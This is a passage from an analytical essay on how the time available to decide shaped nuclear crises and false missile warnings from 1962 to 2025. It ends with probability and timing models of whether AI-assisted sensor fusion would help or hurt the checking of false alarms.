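Twenty years later, six of the advisers published a joint statement, *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Rusk, McNamara and colleagues, 1982). They wrote that a quick decision "could well have produced a much higher risk of catastrophe" and that secrecy in the first week had protected the deliberations from outside pressure. Rusk later recalled that the statement was a group draft and that Bundy had taken the lead (*Dean Rusk interviewed by Richard Rusk and Thomas J. Schoenbaum*, Dean Rusk Oral History Collection, 1985), so it doesn't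 amount to six separate testimonies. All six also had a reason to praise a process they had taken part in.

Congressional leaders had much less time than Kennedy and his advisers to think about the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy first showed them the evidence a few hours before his speech announcing the blockade. Senator Richard Russell said that "we should go now and not wait", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File*. Senator William Fulbright, who had opposed the failed invasion of Cuba the year before, also preferred an invasion to a blockade. Kennedy thought they would have supported the blockade if they had gone through the same five days of deliberation.

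More time might not have led some of those Kennedy consulted to restraint. Russell had softened a little by the next day, but the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the file, October 23* records that he accepted the blockade only because it would lead to removing the missiles by force. The military chiefs had as many days as Kennedy and were still asking for a surprise attack at the end. Bundy moved away from restraint. On Thursday he argued against any action, and on Friday he argued for an air strike.

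If Kennedy had had to give a final order on Tuesday, he would most likely have ordered the bombing of at least the missile sites. By Thursday that was no longer the most likely outcome. The extra days helped because he was already worried about where an attack would lead and kept asking about it. The missiles' growing readiness may also have discouraged an attack, since McNamara had said on the first day that he would oppose a strike on launchers known to have warheads.

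More time did not correct every mistake. Kennedy's advisers believed there were about 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba. There were about 40,000, with short-range nuclear weapons that an American invasion force would probably have met. McNamara learned this only at a conference in Havana in 1992, according to Katzenstein (2025) in *The Missiles of 1962*. Another week of meetings in October 1962 would not have revealed it without better intelligence.

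### The cost of the extra days

Both sides used the time to prepare for war as well as to think. When Russell demanded an invasion, Kennedy replied that it would take several days to assemble the 90,000 or more men required. "So that's what we're doing now," he added, in the tapes quoted by History News Network. The Soviets hurried to finish the missile sites. On 24 October, US Strategic Air Command went to the alert level one step below nuclear war and kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

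The blockade also gave Khrushchev time. Katzenstein describes him flying into a rage at the news and giving "an avalanche of contradictory orders". The ships were still far enough away for him to reconsider, and most of those carrying weapons turned back. Rusk and colleagues stress that the United States avoided any step that would have forced an instant reply. For the same reason, Kennedy let a Soviet tanker through without a search.

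Even so, communication was slow. On Friday 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long private letter offering, in vague terms, to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The letter took about half a day to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the State Department. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a telegraph messenger on a bicycle collected his urgent cables from the embassy. On Saturday morning, before Kennedy had answered the letter, Moscow radio broadcast a second message that also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy's advisers spent much of the day working out which offer stood.

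That Saturday was the most dangerous day of the crisis. A Soviet missile crew in Cuba, acting without permission from Moscow, shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb the launch site if this happened, but he put off the strike. Another U-2, on a flight to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The U-2 got home, but Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken it for a nuclear bomber.

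The third incident was at sea. Kennedy had been worried about submarines since Tuesday, when he called the Pentagon to prohibit depth-charge attacks on them, according to the National Security Archive. The navy instead dropped small practice charges to signal the submarines to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of the signal, but the submarine crews apparently never received it. The Americans also did not know that each Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

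One of them, B-59, ran short of battery power and air and had to surface among American ships. In Katzenstein's account, aircraft dropped flares and fired tracer bullets, and an officer thought the submarine was under attack. He ordered a dive and told the crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer, had stayed on the bridge slightly longer and read an apologetic signal from one of the American ships. The crew did not fire. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, instead remembered the captain giving the order underwater while the charges exploded, and others calming him down. Historians still disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

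Kennedy's week of careful deliberation gave the submarine's officers no extra time. They had minutes to decide and could not consult Moscow. They were in that position partly because he had chosen a blockade, which led the US Navy to search for submarines. An air strike on 20 October would have avoided this encounter, but it would have killed Soviet soldiers on the first day.

In the end, a short deadline seems to have helped because it came with an acceptable way out, which had taken the whole crisis to prepare. On Saturday evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the president needed an answer the next day. He repeated the public offer not to invade Cuba and promised in private that the American missiles would leave Turkey. Khrushchev accepted on Sunday morning and had Moscow radio broadcast his letter because diplomatic cables were too slow. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter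 link the following year.

### 1973 and 1983

American officials had a few hours to handle the next serious scare. On the night of 24 October 1973, towards the end of a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Richard Nixon that the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the United States would not join in enforcing a ceasefire. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, met a handful of officials at about 10:40 p.m. Within roughly an hour they had ordered a worldwide military alert that included nuclear forces. Nixon, who was caught up in the Watergate scandal, did not attend and was reportedly asleep.

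Soviet leaders discussed the alert the next day and decided not to match it. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who was present, later described Brezhnev proposing to let it pass. The crisis ended through a UN Security Council peacekeeping force that excluded American and Soviet troops, and through American pressure on Israel to spare a surrounded Egyptian army. Whether Brezhnev ever meant to send soldiers is disputed, and Israelyan thought he did not. If he was right, American officials in a rushed meeting raised the nuclear risk in response to a bluff, and Soviet leaders, who had more time, ignored the alert.

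Ten years later, in November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an exercise lasting several days in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Neither side intended a threat, but relations were very bad, and only weeks earlier the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had dismissed a false warning of American missiles. Some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher alert during the exercise. Leonard Perroots, an American general responsible for air force intelligence in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the alert level in response. Katzenstein credits Perroots's gut instinct with helping to defuse the situation. The exercise ended on schedule, without any negotiation between the two sides.

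In *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making*, Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues (2022) note a dispute over how dangerous the exercise was. Nate Jones argues that it almost set off a nuclear war, whereas Simon Miles calls it "The War Scare that Wasn't" and doubts that Soviet leaders expected an attack. Unal and colleagues set the dispute aside because they are interested in how people decide under uncertainty. But it matters for judging whether restraint prevented a war. If Miles is right, Perroots's decision was sensible but probably changed little.

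### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought three times since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In the first conflict, at Kargil in 1999, Pakistan raised the risk by sending soldiers to occupy mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India discovered them in early May, and the fighting lasted until late July. India spent those weeks bringing up troops and artillery to retake the peaks, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington on 4 July and agreed with President Bill Clinton to pull back. Bruce Riedel, a White House aide at the meeting, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear missiles. Pakistani officials have denied this.

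In 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and India blamed a group based in Pakistan. India waited 12 days and then bombed a site inside Pakistan. Just one day later, Pakistan carried out its own air raid, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. During the same fighting, an Indian air defence crew mistook one of its own helicopters for an enemy and shot it down, killing the six men on board and a civilian on the ground. American and Gulf officials mediated by phone, and Pakistan released the pilot two days after capturing him, which gave both governments a reason to stop.

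Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state at the time, claimed in his memoirs that India and Pakistan had each believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons, and that his team needed hours to persuade them otherwise. Indian and Pakistani accounts do not confirm this. The two governments also disagree about what the Indian bombs hit and whether India shot down a Pakistani jet.

The conflict of May 2025 began in a similar way. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India again blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, and the two countries fought for four days with aircraft, drones and missiles. By the last morning each was attacking the other's air bases. Reports that Pakistan was calling a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons caused alarm, though its defence minister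 denied that a meeting was planned. The two armies' heads of operations agreed to a ceasefire by telephone on 10 May. Pakistan gives much of the credit to the United States, while India insists that the two countries settled it directly.

In both of the later crises, India's leaders had about two weeks before they acted, and they used the time to prepare an attack. That time may have led them to choose more limited targets, but it did not lead them to a peaceful alternative the way Kennedy's week led him to a blockade. Both governments had the least time to think after the first strikes, when each had to answer the other within a day or less.

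### What comparisons across crises can show

The political scientist Ole Holsti compared the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with the outbreak of the First World War. He and his colleagues coded statements in diplomatic documents from the summer of 1914 for signs of hostility, time pressure and perceived choice. As stress rose, leaders wrote more about the shortage of time and paid more attention to immediate consequences than to distant ones. They increasingly felt that they had no alternatives left but that their enemies were still free to stop. Holsti thought Kennedy and his advisers did better because they worked to give both sides more time. Kennedy had recently read a history of 1914 and did not want to repeat those events.

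The contrast is persuasive, but the 1914 crisis lasted 37 days, from the assassination of the Austrian heir to Britain's entry into the war, while the missile crisis lasted 13. Austria-Hungary spent most of the first 25 days preparing an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to reject. It then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply, and the great powers' mobilisation plans took up much of the remaining time. The length of a crisis seems to matter less than whether leaders still have time when they reach the hardest decisions to reverse.

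Larger datasets have not settled the question. The International Crisis Behavior project, led for decades by Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, has catalogued nearly 500 crises since 1918. It defines a crisis as a situation in which leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. Since every crisis in the data involves time pressure by definition, researchers can compare tighter deadlines with looser ones, but not crises with and without a deadline. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley used the project's data in 2007 and found less violence in crises with more nuclear-armed participants. Nuclear weapons may have made those leaders careful, however fast events were moving.

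How much a state gives up by slowing down depends partly on whether nuclear threats work. Sechser and Fuhrmann, who doubt that they do, examined about 200 threats in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states got their way about a fifth of the time, compared with about a third for other states. Kroenig looked only at the 20 crises he counted between nuclear-armed states. The side with more warheads achieved its main aims in a little over half of his comparisons, and the side with fewer did so in less than a fifth. These results are partly compatible because the studies ask different questions. A nuclear arsenal might be of little use for making demands in general, but a larger one might still help in a confrontation with another nuclear power.

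The Cuban missile crisis shows how much depends on how the outcome is coded. In 1962 the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (2012). The Soviet withdrawal could be coded as a victory for the larger arsenal, but the private promise about Turkey, which Rusk and colleagues confirmed, makes it look more like a bargain. Rusk and colleagues also wrote that nuclear superiority had not been critical, and credited American ships and troops near Cuba. Katzenstein adds that such a large advantage should have deterred Khrushchev from sending the missiles and made Kennedy bolder than he was.

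If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, a state that adopts a confirmation window would lose little bargaining power, because its nuclear threats were achieving little anyway. Kroenig's findings imply that it would lose more, at least if it has the larger arsenal. Neither study measures how long leaders had to decide.

No crisis between nuclear powers has ended in nuclear war, so this research has no such case for comparison. It can draw on a few dozen crises at most, and several involve the same two countries. Slow crises also differ from fast ones in more than speed. The missile crisis began in secret, before anyone had fired, whereas the Indian and Pakistani governments were responding to deaths that the public already knew about. Leaders also partly choose the pace. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of Kennedy's first decisions was not to be rushed. His caution may explain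 both why the crisis was slow and why it ended without a war.

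## What past false alarms show about checking a warning

When a sensor reports missiles, officers first have to find out whether anything has happened, which was not in doubt in most of those crises. Declassified memos and a Senate inquiry show, sometimes to the minute, how American officers checked such reports in 1979 and 1980. There is much less evidence about Soviet and Russian alarms.

### Three levels of alarm

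Warnings at that time went to four command posts. The main one was the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. The others were Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup centre in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three kinds of telephone conference for judging a doubtful signal and gives the number of times each took place.

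| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the four posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the four posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | Senior commanders as well | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 | 0 |

At a missile display conference, commanders only evaluated the data, but at a threat assessment conference they also began to protect their forces, for instance by getting aircraft off the ground. Every routine conference either had a physical cause, such as a heat source that resembled a missile, or followed a change to the sensors. According to NORAD figures published later, there were 43 "possible threat" conferences in 1977 and 255 in 1983. The total from 1977 through 1984 was 1,152, or almost three a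 week.

NORAD thought errors inside the computers themselves happened two or three times a year, but it kept no record of them before June 1980. The two best-known American false alarms came from such errors.

### November 1979: a simulated attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that account a distortion. Technicians were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that nobody could reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person or a machine had caused it.

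The most detailed official account is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not match some satellite and radar data, which they received directly as well as through NORAD. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post still took off, though the president was not aboard.

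Other accounts are more alarming. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft, whereas Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. A later posting by the National Security Archive says that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, but according to Brown the matter was closed by then. Brown was responsible for the system and had reason to defend it, but his account comes from a top-secret memo to the president that admitted several mistakes.

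*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for operators to be sceptical. The false alarm came seven weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

The next alarms came when relations were much worse. The timeline for 3 June combines Hart and Goldwater's report, Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980).

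| Minutes after first signal | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| Soon after | The display clears; crews stop their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
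| 14 | Duty officers hold a missile display conference |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

*False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) reports that the right people recognised the error within two or three minutes. They could tell because the sensors showed nothing, the number of missiles changed in no logical pattern, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

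The resolution time was short, but the alarm lasted half an hour, longer than a real missile would have taken to arrive. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon officer called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the procedures, calling that conference also caused an aircraft to take off.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned. A program installed to catch the error initially missed it. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again, although everyone now knew that the system was producing false warnings. This time NORAD rejected the warning within four minutes, but the bomber crews' alert lasted 17 minutes.

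Engineers traced the problem to a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip was randomly replacing zeros with twos. That explains the missile counts of 2, 200, 220 and 2,020, but it does not obviously explain the 9,000 missiles that the backup centre had seen for a few seconds on 28 May, or the six that the Pentagon saw on 6 June. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the chip fail again.

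NORAD's own screens never showed the missiles, and its staff could not see what their computers were sending to everyone else. After the false alarm, they got a display that showed this, a permanent voice line to the other posts and a different format for the test message. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The new orders were to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before alerting them, in most conditions.

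One famous story about these alarms is a secondhand recollection. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him of being woken at three in the morning with news of 250 missiles, and then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which suggests the November 1979 alarm, and the National Security Archive's 2012 account follows him. Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The missile counts fit Kimball's date better, because the 200 and 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's display on 3 June add up to about 2,200, while the Archive's later posting gives 1,400 for November.

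### When the only check was to wait

In other cases, officers had no display that contradicted the warning. On 3 October 1979, one radar on the West Coast reported with "high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the call at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brown and Brzezinski, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom pointed out that he could have connected the president instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a decision.

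Hart and Goldwater attribute this alarm to a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (Odom, 1979) called that explanation increasingly unlikely and the cause unknown. The officers had dismissed the warning without knowing what caused it.

A threat assessment conference in March 1980 concerned real missiles, which the Soviet Union had launched from near the Kuril Islands for training. The projected impact area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the call ended after five minutes, once officers had determined that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

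Russia's best-known post-Cold War false alarm ended in much the same way. On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. The rocket looked to Russian radar operators like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

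This alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In most accounts, he and his military chiefs tracked the rocket for several minutes, until it was clear that it was heading away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Relations with the West were fairly good, and nobody in Moscow was expecting an attack. Some Russian specialists doubt that the danger was ever serious, and sceptics suspected Yeltsin of exaggerating the story to distract from the war in Chechnya. The public evidence about how the briefcase was used comes largely from Yeltsin and a few officials.

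### Petrov's judgement

Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to work with. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new network of warning satellites. The system reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Ground radars would need perhaps a quarter of an hour to confirm or contradict it.

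Petrov reported a false alarm after a few minutes. He later explained that a real American attack would have begun with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, which the military had rushed into service, and his staff could see no missiles in the satellites' visible-light images. He admitted he had not been sure. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds at an angle the satellites' designers had not allowed for.

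The alarm came at a particularly dangerous time, less than four weeks after Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet political, military and intelligence officials feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike that year.

Petrov's superior, General Yury Votintsev, later confirmed the alarm, but Petrov is the only source for his own reasoning. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats his statement that he broke protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. In other accounts, he telephoned his superiors to report a malfunction, and some say the computers had already alerted the general staff automatically. In those versions, he was advising people who could still have disagreed with him and who would have had radar data before deciding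 on a launch. He may therefore not have prevented a nuclear war by himself, though a report of a genuine attack from his bunker would have taken up much of the time the leaders had.

### A real missile, fired by mistake

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. It flew for about seven minutes, nearly four of them over Pakistan, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force said it tracked the missile from launch. Another sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was there, but Pakistani officers had to judge whether India had meant to fire it and what it carried.

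India could have settled the first point with a phone call, but it did not admit the launch until two days later, and Pakistan complained that nobody had used the military hotline. India initially blamed a technical malfunction and later dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Pakistan did not retaliate. Only one missile had been launched, there was no sign of other Indian forces moving, and a ceasefire in Kashmir had mostly held for a year.

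That reasoning would not have worked in May 2025, when India reportedly fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether one of them carried a nuclear warhead.

### Did the safeguards work, or was it luck?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war in June 1980. They reasoned that people had caught the machines' error, so "the total system worked properly". Brown told Carter that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. A State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack* (Bartholomew, 1980), compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in any decision to retaliate. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy uses the Senate inquiry to argue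 that critics of land-based missiles greatly exaggerate these near misses.

The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this far too comfortable. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he believed the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a Soviet missile test or serious political tension. He also thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than examine how they had designed the system. Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet affairs, complained in a State Department (1979) memo of "complacency" about false alerts. GAO (1985), Congress's auditing agency, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

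American officers handled false alarms better than luck alone would explain. Officers at separate posts checked the direct sensor data in November 1979 and on two days in June 1980, and correctly rejected the warning each time. No American alarm in Hart and Goldwater's count led to a missile attack conference.

But these were also favourable cases. The error lay in computers or communications, so the warning could be checked against the sensors, and the two governments were not in the middle of a confrontation. One false alarm came under worse conditions, on 28 October 1962, the last day of the Cuban missile crisis. A radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida, because a test tape was running just as a satellite came over the horizon. The warning centres could not resolve this before the predicted impact, and learned that the report was false only when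 nothing exploded. Nobody fired, which is reassuring, but a single missile aimed at Florida did not threaten the American deterrent, and a false report of hundreds that day would have been far harder to handle.

We can also learn little from the American checks about what the other side would do. After the false alarms of June 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, which could have seemed to confirm the Americans' original fear. A Pentagon official could only answer, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

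More scepticism also carries risks. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, which an enemy might introduce deliberately.

### What faster software would have changed

Finding the technical fault took far longer than rejecting the warning. Investigators needed days in June 1980 and never fully explained the false alarm of November 1979. Software that recognised a failing component in seconds would have helped, particularly on 3 June, when officers believed the data were wrong but could not say why. Petrov might have benefited even more. The positions of the sun and the satellites are predictable, so a program could have warned him that reflections were likely at that hour. In 1995, a program could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice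 if someone had entered the notice. Little of this requires AI, and NORAD's own repairs included a standard mathematical check for whether a message had changed in transmission.

Software could also predict a missile's landing point sooner than officers did in March 1980. That would not have shortened the wait in October 1979, because there was no missile and the best evidence of a false alarm was that none arrived.

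An AI assessment would probably have been least useful in November 1979. The false data came from a program built to resemble a Soviet attack, so software that assessed only NORAD's picture might well have classified the attack as genuine. Officers caught the error because they could see the sensor data separately. Data fusion that replaced those separate displays with one picture and one confidence score would have removed that check. High confidence alone was weak evidence of an attack, since the radar report of October 1979 and the satellite warning of September 1983 both had it and both were false.

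Petrov's doubts would also have been hard to build into software. A designer could have it treat an attack by five missiles as unlikely, but an enemy that learned of the rule might exploit it. Petrov distrusted the satellites because he knew the military had built the system in a hurry, and the system had no data about that.

The greatest risk would be connecting a faster assessment directly to the response. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command took two minutes to start its engines, about as long as officers took to recognise the error. If software had given the order in two seconds, the crews would have been moving before anyone had looked at the sensors. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. A decision-support system that did both jobs would remove that separation, even if a human approved the result.

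## The odds that a false alarm is resolved in time

In 1979 and 1980, American officers could usually tell within minutes that a warning was false, because other sensors did not support it. Two small models show how much such a check should change confidence in a warning, and when there is time for it. The first uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The second looks at whether the check finishes before the decision is made. The figures in both are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones.

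### What a single alarm means

Suppose a warning sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, or about nine times a year. On a quiet day, the chance that an attack begins in any given hour might be one in a million. In a billion such hours, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be for real attacks.

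In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might be one in 1,000 per hour. In a million of those hours the sensor would detect 990 attacks and give 999 false alarms. An alarm would now mean an attack with a probability of about 50%, although the sensor is no better than before. If a is the chance of an attack in a given hour, the general formula is:

P(attack, given an alarm) = 0.99a / (0.99a + 0.001(1 − a))

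The result depends heavily on a, the number people know least about. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, points out that a probability of nuclear war makes no sense without a stated period. One in a million per hour is almost 1% a year. One in 1,000 per hour is a 27% chance of attack over 13 days, which would be a very dangerous crisis. If the true figure were one in 10,000 an hour, an alarm would mean an attack only 9% of the time, and if it were one in 100, 91% of the time. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, warn that such estimates may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence behind them, and ask how far a prudent leader should take that uncertainty into account when the possible mistake is a nuclear attack.

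During the Cold War, NORAD used a cruder rule. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair as saying that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so an alarm from one sensor would be enough. In the example above, that alarm is no better than a coin toss. Blair added that NORAD worried about saboteurs and was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. A broken satellite could then have had the same effect as one that had detected missiles.

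### A second sensor, and the mistakes it shares

If a second sensor also detects 99% of attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of the first sensor's false alarms, its confirmation raises the chance of an attack in the crisis example from 50% to 99%. If it detects nothing, the chance falls to 1%. On the quiet day, confirmation raises the chance only to 9%, so a leader would still have good reason to doubt the warning.

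These results hold only if the two sensors make mistakes independently. If the same false data can reach both, or the same faulty software processes both signals, some errors will affect both sensors. The next table uses the crisis example and assumes that the second sensor still wrongly confirms 1% of the remaining errors.

| Share of first-sensor errors that also fool the second | Chance of attack if the second sensor confirms | Chance of attack if it is silent |
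|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 66% | 2% |

The second sensor's silence remains good evidence against an attack in all three rows, because a real attack would almost certainly have set the sensor off. But that is true only if the sensor could see the attack. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes examines gives a type of sensor its best rating, green, when it covers at least 75% of the threat area. If there were a one-in-four chance that the second sensor could not see the relevant area, the chance of attack after its silence would be 20% instead of 1%.

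Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, shows how much can depend on independence. Marsh put the rate of serious false alarms at one a year. A president willing to launch on one kind of sensor could therefore face a decision about a false attack roughly once a year. Marsh then required two false alarms to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch. For land-based missiles with a warning of 30 minutes, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the average wait for that coincidence is:

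365 × 24 × 60 / 27 ≈ 19,467 years

Marsh considered this a lower bound, partly because the calculation counted two errors in the same kind of sensor as a coincidence. But it leaves out the possibility that a single cause affects both kinds of sensor. If one serious false alarm in 100 had such a cause, the average wait would be about 100 years. Marsh acknowledged that sabotage would shorten the wait.

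An AI system that combines data from both sensors could introduce this kind of shared error. Suppose the software halves the second sensor's independent error rate, from 1% to 0.5%, but has a flaw that makes 5% of the first sensor's false alarms look confirmed. In the crisis example, confirmation would then mean a 95% chance of attack, down from 99%, even though the software makes fewer independent errors. Testing might not reveal the flaw, since engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack and must rely heavily on simulations.

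Fusion also has advantages. Software can quickly check whether two sensors show a launch at the same time and place, which would seldom happen if the readings were unrelated errors. It can also combine signals too weak to raise an alarm separately. An operator can still check each alert against the sensor's settings and raw data, as an operator does in a War on the Rocks commentary, if the software displays the two feeds separately and not just its own assessment.

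A single confidence score could also lead an officer to count the crisis twice. If designers include political tension among the inputs, a score of 50% already reflects the higher chance of attack. An officer who treats the score as sensor evidence alone, and then adjusts it upwards because relations are bad, will be too confident that the attack is real.

### The race between checking and deciding

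Even an excellent check is useless if it finishes too late. The simplest model of resolution time assumes that an unexplained false alarm has the same chance of being explained in every minute, however long it has already lasted. The share still unresolved when the decision time runs out is then:

e^(−decision time / average resolution time)

If resolution takes five minutes on average, 37% of false alarms are still unresolved after five minutes and 13.5% after 10. These percentages depend only on the ratio of the time available to the average resolution time. The table shows how they change when software shortens one or both times.

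| Effect of the software | Average resolution time | Decision time | False alarms left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 13.5% |
| Halves resolution time only | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.8% |
| Halves both | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes | 13.5% |
| Halves decision time only | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 37% |
| Halves resolution time, quarters decision time | 2.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 37% |

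In this model, AI makes a leader safer only if it speeds up checking a warning by a larger factor than it shortens the time to decide. That time might shrink because commanders expect an answer sooner once the software is fast, or because the opponent's forces have also become faster.

Software also cannot shorten the wait for a missile to come into radar view. Suppose a fixed wait like this takes up half of the five-minute average checking time. With 10 minutes to decide, 5% of false alarms would remain unresolved. If software halved the rest of the checking time, but the decision time also fell by half to 5 minutes, the figure would rise to 13.5%.

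Marsh estimated how much time a president would lose by waiting for a second kind of sensor to detect an attack. For land-based missiles, the president would have 20.5 minutes without waiting, and 17.5 minutes if the second detection came late. Losing three minutes seems reasonable for the extra certainty. For a submarine attack, waiting would leave 2.5 minutes at best and no time at worst. An allowance for shock and confusion among the launch crews would use up much of the remaining time.

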